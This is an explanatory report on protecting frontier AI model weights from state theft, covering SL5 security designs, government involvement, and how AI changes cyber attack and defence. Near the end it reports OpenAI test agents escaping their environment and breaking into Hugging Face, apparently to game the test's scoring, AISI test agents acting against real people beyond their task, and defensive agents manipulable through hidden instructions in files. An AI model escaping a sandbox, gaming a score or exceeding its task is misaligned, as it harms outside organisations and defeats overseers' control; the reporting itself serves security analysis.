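Nobody has shown whether a developer can serve a popular model to the public and reliably keep a top-tier state from copying its weights. The case that weights can't be protected is much weaker for a model that a few hundred people use on an isolated network.

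### Would the weights still be worth having?

Chinese models score about as well on a range of tests as the best American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Smuggling a one-terabyte model past good checks on outgoing data might take about as long, roughly 200 days. If Chinese spies began copying a model on the day of its release and needed all that time, they would finish around the time Chinese companies had a similar model of their own.

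Banerjee argues that stolen weights are worth little if anyone can download models that are only a couple of months behind. He sees more value in stealing a model before its release, especially one that speeds up AI research. In his example, a company uses an unreleased model that makes its research five times faster, and a lagging country steals it to speed up its own. The theft would then be useful over a much longer period, because the spies could start copying the model before the public knew it existed.

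Delay also protects a single model better than it protects a developer. A state that spends three years getting into a company can wait inside and copy the latest model instead of the one that was new when it started. The stolen model is out of date only by the time between the end of its training and the end of the copying, so a slow break-in followed by a fast transfer can still get the state a nearly current model. And a model that can help design a biological weapon stays dangerous after newer ones overtake it.

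### Will developers adopt the measures?

So far, the prediction that developers won't adopt strong enough measures has held up better than the claim that no measures could work. The reviews that EconoTimes reported in December 2026 still rated Anthropic and OpenAI no higher than SL3. One former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that his guess was that the company's leaders understood the danger but expected to lose power if they fell behind, and didn't expect to lose their jobs over bad security. David Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI until September 2026, had a milder complaint. He told Vox that time pressure had made it hard to be careful enough. According to Lebanon24, he thought the pressure remained even though security had improved.

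The measures might be less disruptive than their critics assume. Nevo told AI Frontiers that SL5 doesn't require a whole company to work in a sealed building, because the rules would apply only to small groups working directly with the most sensitive weights. Brundage accepts that a company can't adopt a measure that halves its speed or drives its researchers to a rival. He thinks governments and companies could reduce the burden by sharing research and publishing secure designs. He also thinks developers should stop trying to protect most of their research ideas and concentrate on the weights.

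A company that expects to lose its weights however much it spends has little reason to pay for SL5, and without SL5 the loss is more likely.

Jason Ross Arnold argued in War on the Rocks (2025) that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while AI models improve within months. If he is right, states could have a good chance of stealing the models of the next two or three years even if work on these defences starts now, but a much poorer chance of stealing later ones.

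## What would state-proof security take, and can government help deliver it?

The slowest parts of SL5, the highest security level, to put in place are shielded buildings, chips with protections that manufacturers have yet to add, and vetted staff. RAND's 2024 study lists what RAND considers the minimum measures for SL5. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues specifies the slowest ones, because a developer can't add them quickly once it has a model worth stealing.

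### Inside an SL5 system

The draft describes a network within a network. Researchers work on the outer network, which has no connection to the internet but can link several sites, including an office in a city such as San Francisco. The outer network contains weight enclaves, small isolated networks that hold the weights and the machines that train or run the model. Each enclave occupies a single facility and exchanges data with the outer network only through a few controlled interfaces.

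Machines in an enclave run only code that the developer has tested and digitally signed, and nobody can write and run programs there interactively. Research experiments designed by an AI model run on confined machines outside the enclave, so malicious instructions hidden in them don't run next to the weights.

| Measure | What it makes harder | What it costs researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Enclaves that run only approved code | Getting malicious software to the weights | New code that touches the weights has to wait for testing |
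| A hardware cap on outgoing data | Sending the file out over the network | Training one model across distant sites may become impossible |
| Two encryptors in a row on links between sites | Reading traffic from a tapped cable | A failed device can cut the link |
| Shielded rooms and server racks | Picking up signals that equipment gives off | No phones, wireless devices or video calls |
| Vetting, monitoring and two-person rules | Using a bribed or planted employee | Slower hiring, and colleagues who have to be present |
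| Checks on suppliers and their parts | Tampering with chips or selling counterfeits | Fewer products to choose from, ordered years ahead |
| Screening of incoming data | Sabotaging a model with poisoned training data | New data has to wait in a separate holding area |

Two encryptors from different manufacturers each encrypt the data before it crosses the cable. An intelligence service that has found or planted a flaw in one company's device still has to break the other. Thiergart and colleagues took this design from the NSA's "Rule of Two" guideline. They aren't certain that even two encryptors can protect a long-distance link from a top-tier state, and they ask other specialists for evidence either way.

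Shielding is necessary because computers give off faint electrical and radio signals that vary with the data they process, and a spy with a good receiver can sometimes recover some of that data. The draft adapts the building rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, usually without windows, and people enter through a pair of interlocking doors. Inside the enclaves, shielded racks weaken the signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Shielding probably matters more for keys than for weights, because a faint signal could leak a key long before it leaked terabytes of weights.

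Supplier checks have to start before the chips are made. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that block the rest of the server from reading their memory, encrypt the data they send each other and detect physical tampering. Manufacturers have to design these features in, so a developer needs to ask for them years before delivery. Once the chips are finished, the developer would test a sample to see whether the protections work.

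Screening incoming data is the least developed measure. According to the draft, the best available methods don't reliably catch malicious data from a sophisticated attacker, and research is needed.

RAND's list adds that, at SL5, every answer should take the same time to produce, so that attackers learn nothing from the timing. Engineers should formally verify the most important hardware, which means proving mathematically that it does what its design says. RAND also wants eight independent layers of security, up from four at SL4. An attacker with a 50% chance of getting through each layer would have a 6% chance of getting through four and a 0.4% chance of getting through all eight. Real layers are rarely that independent, because one corrupt administrator may have access to several.

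### The cost in research speed

RAND's experts gave widely differing estimates of how much such measures would harm productivity. Some of the harm would come from small delays that add up. A researcher with a new idea for fine-tuning a protected model would have to submit the code, wait for someone to test and sign it, and repeat this after every mistake. RAND also expects security to take priority over uptime, so an engineer could not plug in an outside device even to diagnose a critical fault on the isolated network.

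The rules about who may enter a room could cost even more. The draft requires every place with access to the outer network to be in a shielded area. Two people with the highest of the draft's five levels of vetting must be present there at all times, and anyone with a lower level needs a constant escort. A company with 500 researchers on the network would have to vet all of them to the highest level or find escorts for those who weren't. This is hard to reconcile with Nevo's assurance that strict rules would apply only to small groups, so either the draft will have to change or SL5 will affect many more people than he suggests.

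A developer can reduce these costs by protecting less. The draft sets different building requirements depending on whether the developer fears only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research ideas. Protecting ideas is especially disruptive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that strong protection for them affects remote work, travel and communication. Protecting weights is less disruptive because staff who have no access to them can't carry them abroad.

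### Running a finished model

In 2024, RAND thought that using models in production at SL5 needed more research and development. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) covers a narrower case, purpose-built data centres that only run trained models, and concludes that proven technologies are enough to build them to SL5 today.

The design relies on data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. An intruder who sends a malicious question in through a diode can't use the same connection to send anything back. Answers still have to leave through another connection, so the developer has to control how much data it carries.

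The centres would have limited connections, fixed software and few people allowed inside. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. This partly answers Thiergart's question about whether anyone can serve a model at SL5. A government department probably could, but that doesn't mean a company could do the same for a chatbot with millions of customers. The centres also wouldn't suit the main use the draft standard is designed for, a company whose models do AI research, because researchers keep changing their software.

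RAND still recommends detailed design and prototyping, so its claim rests on engineering analysis and not on a facility that has survived an attack.

It would also be hard to turn old data centres into the new kind. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* similarly says that security features are simpler and less expensive to include from the start, and that some are impossible to add later. Companies are building AI data centres at record speed, so each year without a secure design adds more buildings that would be hard to convert.

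### How long and how much?

The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the draft standard, wants developers to be able to adopt SL5, though not necessarily immediately. Developers would prepare the buildings, hardware and procedures in advance and switch to them when a model became dangerous or valuable enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives three to six months for the switch, and the 2026 draft gives six.

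Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for IFP, gives the largest published figure for the cost and proposes a national programme lasting two to three years. The programme would start with a feasibility study and small prototypes, then move to full-scale data centres owned by the government. For comparison, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders. RAND (2024), a press release for the original study, covers the measures developers should adopt first, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems.

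| Source and date | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, May 2024 | First priority measures feasible within a year | Judgement, drawing on expert interviews |
| RAND, May 2024 | SL5 not yet possible; some measures may take years | Judgement, drawing on expert interviews |
| Ladish, 2024 | SL5 would take about a third of a company's budget | Personal guess |
| Thiergart, May 2025 | The work has to happen in one to two years and is about three years late | Personal judgement |
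| Nevo, 2025 | Two to three years for the programme; tens of billions of dollars for full-scale facilities | Judgement, with no calculation shown |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | SL5 available by 2028 or 2029, then six months to activate | Target |
| RAND, August 2026 | SL5 centres for running models can be built now | Engineering analysis |
| RAND, August 2026 | SL3 within six to 12 months | Planning estimate for a list of controls |

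None of the SL5 figures comes with a calculation that others could check. Nevo's estimate of tens of billions is especially hard to interpret because he doesn't separate the cost of security from the cost of the data centre. A large AI data centre is expensive even without shielding, and its owner would have bought most of the chips anyway. The extra cost of SL5 could be a small part of his figure, or the figure could leave out costs to developers, such as slower research.

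The sum is large, but the industry as a whole could afford it. IAPS reports that American data-centre operators were planning to invest hundreds of billions of dollars annually. If they invested $300 billion a year, a programme costing $30 billion over three years would add $10 billion a year, or about 3%. A single developer would find it much harder to pay for the programme alone, which fits Ladish's guess.

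The Task Force worries more about the timetable than about the money. In May 2025 Thiergart spoke of giving developers the option of SL5 within three years, with the main work taking one to two years. Ten months later the group had a first draft covering only part of what SL5 requires, and its target had become 2028 or 2029. The draft notes that OpenAI expected to have automated AI researchers by 2028. These are the systems that SL5 is meant to protect, and the Institute for Security and Technology thinks they are likely to arrive before SL5 does on the current path.

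The six months needed for activation also create a risk. A developer that waits until tests show a model is dangerous will keep it under weaker protection until the move is complete. A spy may already have a copy by then, and moving the original into a shielded building won't recover the stolen copy.

### What the government has that companies lack

Nevo argues that a highly secure AI data centre is unlikely without government support. Thiergart thinks companies can reach SL4 without an alliance with government, but that the two must build SL5 together. In its 2024 study, RAND also expected developers to need help from the national security community. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that private companies could not stop a determined intelligence service by themselves.

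The best argument for government help is that governments could share intelligence about threats. An intelligence agency may learn that a foreign service has compromised a chip supplier or is trying to recruit a particular engineer, but it can't tell a company whose staff lack security clearances. Nevo wants quicker clearances for key employees, regular reports on threats to AI companies, and emergency warnings.

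Vetting staff is a related problem. Thiergart and colleagues propose that employees complete a form modelled on the one for government clearances, which the employer would check against sources it can lawfully use. At the highest levels, they add interviews with the employee and people who know them, and repeat the screening every 13 months. They think this is the closest companies can get to government clearance, but doubt that it is enough against a top-priority operation. Laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely employers can monitor their staff. Nevo suggests changing employment law for sensitive AI jobs, as the United States has done for nuclear power.

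The state also controls some equipment. According to the draft, encryptors that the NSA has certified for government secrets might be preferable, but only agencies and their contractors can get them. The same restriction applies to a government programme that certifies trusted chip manufacturers. Nevo says the government has also withheld some technology for resisting physical tampering from companies because it is sensitive. He wants agencies to license or release it where they can.

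Shielding itself is a weaker example, because the draft relies on published government specifications, one of them from 1992, and a company with enough money could build to them. The company would still have to certify its own work, because the draft assigns certification to the developer's chief security officer or site security manager. The Task Force asks whether such self-certification means much. Government inspectors would be more independent, and agencies such as the NSA have attack teams that could legally test the building with methods no commercial firm may use.

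These advantages are a stronger argument for a partnership on vetting, equipment and intelligence than for government ownership, because a company could get most of them through contracts and a change in the law.

### Contractor or national laboratory?

Aschenbrenner expected the relationship between AI developers and the government to resemble the one between the US Defense Department and companies such as Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A defence contractor owns its business and employs its own engineers, but handles secret work in approved buildings, with cleared staff and under government rules. An AI developer could start working this way fairly quickly. It would keep its commercial products and gain access to classified warnings and better encryptors.

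Nevo would prefer the most secure data centres to be more like the Department of Energy's national laboratories, with the government owning the buildings and public-private partnerships running them. Several developers could then share facilities that none of them would pay for alone, which would reduce the competitive disadvantage of spending more on security than a rival. The government could also set the design before construction began.

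| | Defence contractor | National laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the secure site | The company | The government |
| Who pays at first | The company, which may recover costs through contracts | Mainly taxpayers |
| How quickly it could start | Sooner, using existing staff and business | Later, after studies, prototypes and construction |
| Main security weakness | Subcontractors and ordinary company networks | Several developers' weights may be in one place |
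| Independence from the government | More | Less |

Insiders have leaked secrets under both arrangements. Snowden was a contractor, and Fuchs spied at Los Alamos. A change of ownership wouldn't remove the danger from insiders.

Another drawback of a shared site is that a state that breached it might take several companies' best models at once. Separate enclaves with separate keys and administrators would reduce that risk, but the companies would still share guards, a building and probably some suppliers.

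Nevo's smaller prototypes could be useful before ownership is settled. They would run models but not train them, serve government users, and give emergency protection to models whose importance became clear only after training. Moving such a model into a prototype would protect it only from later theft, because a model trained on an ordinary company network has already been exposed for months.

### Would government involvement make things worse?

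The government's own security failures are a reason to doubt that it can help. The NSA took years to implement a two-person rule, and intruders stole background files on 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. Putting AI researchers through the clearance system would create more such files for a foreign service to steal. Giving an agency drawings of a developer's defences would also give spies a second place to steal them from.

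But agencies differ, and OPM's badly protected network is weak evidence of how well the NSA can certify an encryptor. Developers can also benefit from a government warning without storing weights on a government network. This argument supports a partnership limited to particular kinds of help more strongly than it supports government-owned data centres, where agencies would have to follow their own rules every day.

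Foreign staff are a harder problem. Thiergart says that a very high proportion of technical staff at American AI companies are not US citizens, and that some of them hold positions nobody else could fill. Her figures are informal, but she has worked with the companies. She considers ordinary clearances too slow for the industry, and thinks the usual division of secret work into small compartments would reduce productivity too much. She wants the United States to accept anyone who wishes to work with it and can pass a new kind of screening.

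The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from accessing two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, forced the company to switch both off for everyone. A similar nationality rule for employees who handle weights might remove some of the people who know how to run and protect them, and a developer can't replace those people as easily as it can turn a service back on.

Citizenship is a poor test of loyalty. Fuchs was a foreigner, but Theodore Hall and David Greenglass were American citizens. Individual vetting is fairer and probably more accurate, though it is hard to check someone's past in a country whose government may be trying to recruit them. The Task Force has not settled how to screen non-citizens to an equivalent standard. Until it does, the practical answer is to have most researchers, whatever their nationality, work through interfaces that don't let them copy the weights.

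The third objection is that an administration with physical control of the most capable models could use them for surveillance or against political opponents, and secrecy rules might stop employees from telling anyone. Better protection from foreign spies would then make the weights easier for one government to misuse.

A partnership could divide that control. The draft already requires two people to approve operations on weights. If one had to work for the company and the other for the government, neither side could properly authorise a copy alone. Courts and Congress would need to enforce the arrangement, because government guards could still seize the machines. The contractor model leaves the company in a stronger position to object, which is a good reason to try it first.

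Keeping agencies out of data centres wouldn't free developers from government power. The June order took two commercial models offline even though the government owned none of the servers. And if a company can't protect its weights, keeping agencies out may let a foreign government get them.

### What the US government did in 2026

The June order was the most forceful measure of the year, but it did nothing directly to stop theft, because a spy who has broken into a company's servers doesn't need permission to use its product. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the reported causes of the order included ways around the safeguards in public models, as well as the unauthorised access to restricted ones. The order also created uncertainty for customers who were using the models to find and fix software flaws.

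More relevant work came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government body that publishes many of the security standards American organisations use. In July it issued a first draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security, and gives basic recommendations. The draft draws on experience with high-performance computing, from which AI data centres inherited much of their architecture. NIST (2026) also published the programme for a workshop that month, which included talks on the SL5 standard and RAND's work on SL3.

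NIST has a gap to fill. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that existing standards don't define weights as critical data, and that the connections between AI chips have no points where traffic can be inspected. Developers therefore treat their sites like traditional data centres or invent their own controls, and there is no consistent way to judge the result.

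Companies don't have to follow NIST's draft guidance, though. The law-firm briefing *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* suggests that the draft's recommendations may become part of federal purchasing rules and commercial practice, which could matter a good deal to developers that sell to the government. The same briefing reports that agencies have been banning some foreign-made data-centre equipment, which may block a few of the ways attackers could get in through suppliers.

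Replacing that equipment won't be easy. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes a warning that China makes most of the world's generators, transformers and other important data-centre components, and could delay deliveries. A secure site that has to avoid Chinese parts may therefore take longer to build.

The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September is voluntary. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could in principle check how well a company guards its weights, but a company that did badly would face no legal penalty under the accord.

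These measures leave out the expensive and slow parts of Nevo's plan: the prototypes, the data centres and a vetting system that suits the industry. Even the design work has relied on other funding, as RAND paid for its August 2026 study of secure data centres from its own income and philanthropic gifts. A two-to-three-year government programme that began in January 2027 would finish between the start of 2029, halfway through the Task Force's target period of 2028 to 2029, and the start of 2030, just after that period ends.

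## Does more capable AI help the attacker or the defender?

By the time a programme like Nevo's could finish, AI models will probably do much of the work of both attacking and defending networks. Researchers have measured attack far better than defence, because a test clearly shows whether a model took over a network. The break-ins that a good defence prevents are much harder to count.

### Tests on simulated networks

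The best figures come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, often before their release. AISI lets the models attack cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

In April 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at this range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to finish, succeeding in three attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16. By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts. Ten attempts is a small sample, and an equally good model would do that much better by luck more than 10% of the time. But the newer version was also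 the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

Nobody was defending either range, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. They also started with access to the network. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate networks for office work, administration and research, and the model has to gain control of the Windows computers in the research network. Unlike in The Last Ones, the designers did not plant a route for the models to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

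OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the UK's hardest cybersecurity test. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that its successor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, less than a specialist on $250,000 a year earns in an hour and a half.

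The range was still easier to break into than a real company with a good security team. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main reasons. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI system responding to the attack. AISI turned off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems sooner than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the results as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, but he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

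AISI also turned off the safeguards that make public models refuse to help with attacks. The results are therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do with the models. They are more relevant to a state, which could train or steal a model and run it without safeguards.

### How quickly the models are improving

AISI also uses shorter tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a single system. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes.

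In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete on their own, measured by how long an expert would need, was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The size of the jump is unclear because both models solved nearly all of the longest tasks. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and most task times across the set are estimates rather than measurements of people doing the work.

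Results from METR, a research non-profit that runs similar tests on software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. This agrees with AISI's trend, which makes it less likely that AISI's trend comes from an odd choice of tasks. But neither trend can be converted into the probability that an attacker steals model weights, because the attacker also has to deal with people trying to stop the theft.

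### Did Mythos break into classified systems?

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours, citing General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. If literally true, this would be the most alarming evidence in this debate, because American agencies keep their most sensitive secrets on those systems.

A US official gave a narrower account twelve days later, in Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that intelligence agencies had worked with Anthropic to test some highly sensitive systems and that Mythos had found vulnerabilities within hours. This did not mean the model could exploit them in that time, the official said. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government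 test*, adds that this was a red-team exercise, in which an organisation tests its own defences, and that nobody claims an outsider compromised a real system.

Neither account is strong evidence. Warner was repeating what someone else had told him. The official spoke anonymously and may have wanted to limit the embarrassment, and didn't rule out that Mythos exploited some of the flaws later. The NSA declined to comment.

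The narrower account is more plausible because large systems nearly always contain flaws. Outsiders can't tell how much easier Mythos would make a real attack without knowing how serious these flaws were or how much access the agencies gave it at the start. Classified systems generally have no internet connection, so a foreign service with an equally good model would still need a way in.

### Break-ins at real companies

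Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI, which it disclosed in September 2026, shows more clearly what a model adds to a small team. The three researchers found that OpenAI's public forum was running an outdated image-processing program. They asked Claude to write code to exploit a flaw in that program. Claude Opus 4.8 failed over several sessions, but the newer Claude Opus 5 succeeded.

The researchers then carried out the rest of the break-in themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. They reached OpenAI's private code through employees' accounts, then stopped and reported the flaws, which OpenAI fixed within 14 hours. They used a version of Claude with fewer restrictions that Anthropic provides to approved security researchers.

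NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI* reports that the break-in took a few days of the model's time and a few hours of the researchers'. It was part of a two-month project that used less than $3,000 worth of AI and also found flaws in other companies' products. This is good evidence that AI makes a skilled team faster, but weaker evidence that it can beat a strong defence, because a routine software update would have removed the flaw that let the team in.

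In July, the same month as that break-in, OpenAI's AI agents (models that work through a task with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped the test environment and entered Hugging Face's working network, according to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to work out how the test was scored.

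The attack on Hugging Face matters because it happened on a real company's network and no person directed it. But Hugging Face exists to share files over the internet, so its network is much more exposed than an isolated network that holds model weights.

States have begun to use such tools too. Booz Allen says suspected Chinese state hackers reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. The company sells cyber services and is calling for more spending on them, so its interpretation should be treated with some caution. Tom's Hardware also describes an autonomous attack by China-linked hackers that month and names Taiwan's government as the target.

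### Finding the flaws first

A defender can use the same models to find flaws before an attacker does. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it set up Project Glasswing to give selected organisations access to the model so that they could repair important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the project as worth more than $100 million. Mythos has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, according to *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* from New Zealand's NCSC.

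That figure is the number of flaws found, and a flaw remains useful to attackers until the vendor writes a fix and customers install it. Project Glasswing's value therefore depends on how many of these flaws customers have patched and how many of them attackers would otherwise have used.

Other models may soon find the same flaws. Sceptics quoted by Epoch AI note that GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. More than 100 security specialists made a similar point in a letter asking the US government to lift its June order against Anthropic's newest models. They argued that the order took good tools away from defenders while adversaries advanced rapidly. The NSA itself lost access to Mythos during the government's dispute with Anthropic, according to a New York Times report cited in Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt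 systems* (2026).

Once a fix is public, attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. AI speeds up that comparison, and Haigh advises organisations to install fixes within hours rather than days.

But installing updates quickly has its own risks. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Quick installation also helps an attacker who has tampered with the update. A company that waited six weeks before installing new versions would have avoided the XZ backdoor, which Andres Freund discovered after about a month. It would still have installed the SolarWinds backdoor, which went unnoticed for about eight months, and it would have left every ordinary flaw unpatched for six weeks. A developer can reduce the conflict between updating quickly and updating safely by having AI test each update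 on a copy of its systems first, and by running as little outside software as possible near the weights.

### Removing flaws and watching for intruders

Fixing flaws one at a time is slow, so some defenders try to remove whole classes of them. Many serious flaws come from programming languages that let a program read or write the wrong part of a computer's memory. Google reported in 2024 that such errors made up 24% of the vulnerabilities in its Android operating system, down from 76% in 2019. It did this mainly by writing new code in safer languages, without rewriting most of the old code. AI could make rewriting old code much less expensive, though it could also introduce new mistakes.

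With machine-checked proofs, engineers write down exactly what a program should do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code does it in every case. The best-known example is seL4, the small core of an operating system, whose developers completed their proof in 2009. The work took about 20 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years.

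If AI could write most of the proof, formal verification would become practical for more software. The program that limits what can leave a weight enclave would be an obvious place to start, because it can be short. However, the seL4 proof assumes the hardware works correctly, so it does not protect against a tampered chip.

AI can also read logs continuously, which no human team could do at a large company. If a transfer takes 30 days, raising the developer's daily chance of noticing it from 1% to 5% would increase the share of such thefts it notices from 26% to 79%. But an AI that wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 records would raise 1,000 false alarms a day if it read a million records daily, so the AI would also have to investigate most of them. An intruder who can alter the logs could still hide from it.

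AISI has measured how well successive models attack, but the defensive gains in this example are hypothetical. This difference in evidence doesn't mean attackers are ahead. Zero Energy had no AI defender, so the test could not measure how much one would help.

### Why the balance changes over time

The next few years may be the worst for defenders. Organisations everywhere depend on software built up over decades, and AI models are finding its flaws faster than organisations can repair them. An attacker can use a new flaw the day it is discovered, while the defender has to wait for a fix, test it and install it everywhere.

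In the longer run, defenders could benefit more. They can check new code before anyone uses it, and a flaw they remove stays removed. But companies keep adding code, and each better model may find flaws that earlier ones missed. Defenders would then do well only if they got each new model first and acted quickly.

Defenders will often get more capable AI first, because developers can use their models before release and restrict who has access afterwards. According to Haigh, AISI's work indicates that open-weight models are four to six months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. He expects open models to be as capable as Astra during 2027. Weaker attackers would then have such a model before the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. A top state might not have to wait for an open model, since it could train its own or steal one.

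### Why a frontier developer may gain more than most

A frontier developer has the best available model and needs to protect only a small amount of code especially well. This table uses invented figures to show why the amount of code matters. In both cases, the developer finds and fixes 90% of the serious flaws, and the attacker has a 20% chance of finding each remaining flaw.

| Code protecting the weights | Flaws at first | Flaws left | Chance that the attacker finds at least one |
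|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 10 | 89% |
| Small | 10 | 1 | 20% |

Fixing 90 flaws in the large codebase barely helps, because the attacker needs only one of the remaining ten. Fixing the same share helps far more in the small codebase, where only one flaw remains. If the attacker's model were better and had a 50% chance of finding each flaw, its chance of finding at least one would rise to nearly 100% in the large codebase and 50% in the small one. A real attack usually needs more than one flaw, so these numbers overstate the danger of each flaw.

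The developer can also afford to attack itself continually. At $168 a run, $10 million would pay for about 60,000 runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's, or more than 160 a day for a year. The developer would first have to build a realistic copy of its network, and its engineers would have to fix whatever the model found.

AI could ease a top state's shortage of skilled people. A team that can't hire hundreds of specialists might use models to study a developer's custom hardware or to run several operations at once. Developers gain in the same way and probably need the help more. Anthropic, for example, had only a few dozen security staff in early 2024.

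AI does not speed up every part of a theft. A model might get into a network in a day instead of a month, but sending 2 terabytes of weights through a hardware cap of 1 megabit a second would still take 185 days. As models improve, controls that rely on physical limits should therefore lose less value than those that rely on attackers being slow or unskilled. A better model might still find ways to compress the weights further, which would shorten the transfer.

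If an attacker steals the weights, the developer loses part of its advantage in defence. The attacker gets a hacking tool as good as the developer's own, with no safeguards, and can use it to look for a way to steal the next model.

### What AI does little to prevent

A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that if both sides have similar tools for finding vulnerabilities, the advantage will shift to areas where people can still add something, such as insider threats and operations that combine hacking with physical access. Top states are especially good at these. Proving that software works correctly doesn't stop an administrator from taking a bribe, and scanning code doesn't reveal a spy in the maintenance team. Log review might catch a bribed employee who copies files in an unusual way, but probably not one whose ordinary job includes moving them. Tampered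 hardware may leave no sign in the software.

An AI agent used for defense can also become an insider threat. An agent that repairs code or reads security logs needs broad access, and an attacker might manipulate it with instructions hidden in the files it reads. It might also exceed its instructions without an attacker's help. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents in one of AISI's own tests took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. A developer should therefore treat a defensive agent like a new employee, with no permission to copy the weights or change the cap on outgoing data.

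## Could anyone tell whether the defence works or has already failed?

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer can discover a theft of its weights only by noticing the intruder's entry, the transfer of the file or, later, someone's use of the copy. If it misses all of these, it can't tell whether its defences held.

### How long intruders stay hidden

Spies usually go undiscovered for much longer than criminals. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by the Google-owned security company, gives a median dwell time (the time between an intruder's entry and discovery) of 14 days for all its 2025 cases and 122 days for espionage. The average was 393 days for intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor often hidden in equipment that ordinary security software can't monitor.

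Suppose an intruder started copying a 2-terabyte file on the day of entry. If outbound transfers were capped at 1 megabit a second, the intruder would have about two-thirds of the file after 122 days, the usual time it takes to detect espionage. At 100 megabits a second, the intruder would have all of it in under two days. Detection that slow can therefore stop a theft only if the cap is very low.

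The real median for espionage is probably longer than 122 days, because Mandiant can count only the intrusions that someone found. If spies broke into 100 companies and 60 eventually noticed, half of them within 122 days, only 30 of the 100 would have found the spies in that time. Most companies have large networks with many unmonitored parts, so a developer watching a small, isolated network should be better at finding intruders, though a top-priority operation should also be harder to detect than the average one.

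Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. If they discover an intrusion after 393 days, they have no record of the first 303, so they may never learn how the intruder got in. Intruders also erase logs. Mandiant recommends immediately copying every log to a central store and raising an alarm if a machine stops sending them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) adds that routers and similar devices have so little storage that investigators may struggle even to confirm that an attacker was there.

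### Who found SolarWinds and Storm-0558

SolarWinds learned about the backdoor in its product from FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim. According to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*, FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December 2020. By then the intruders had been in SolarWinds' network for about 23 months. GAO at first dated the start of the campaign to September 2019, eight months too late.

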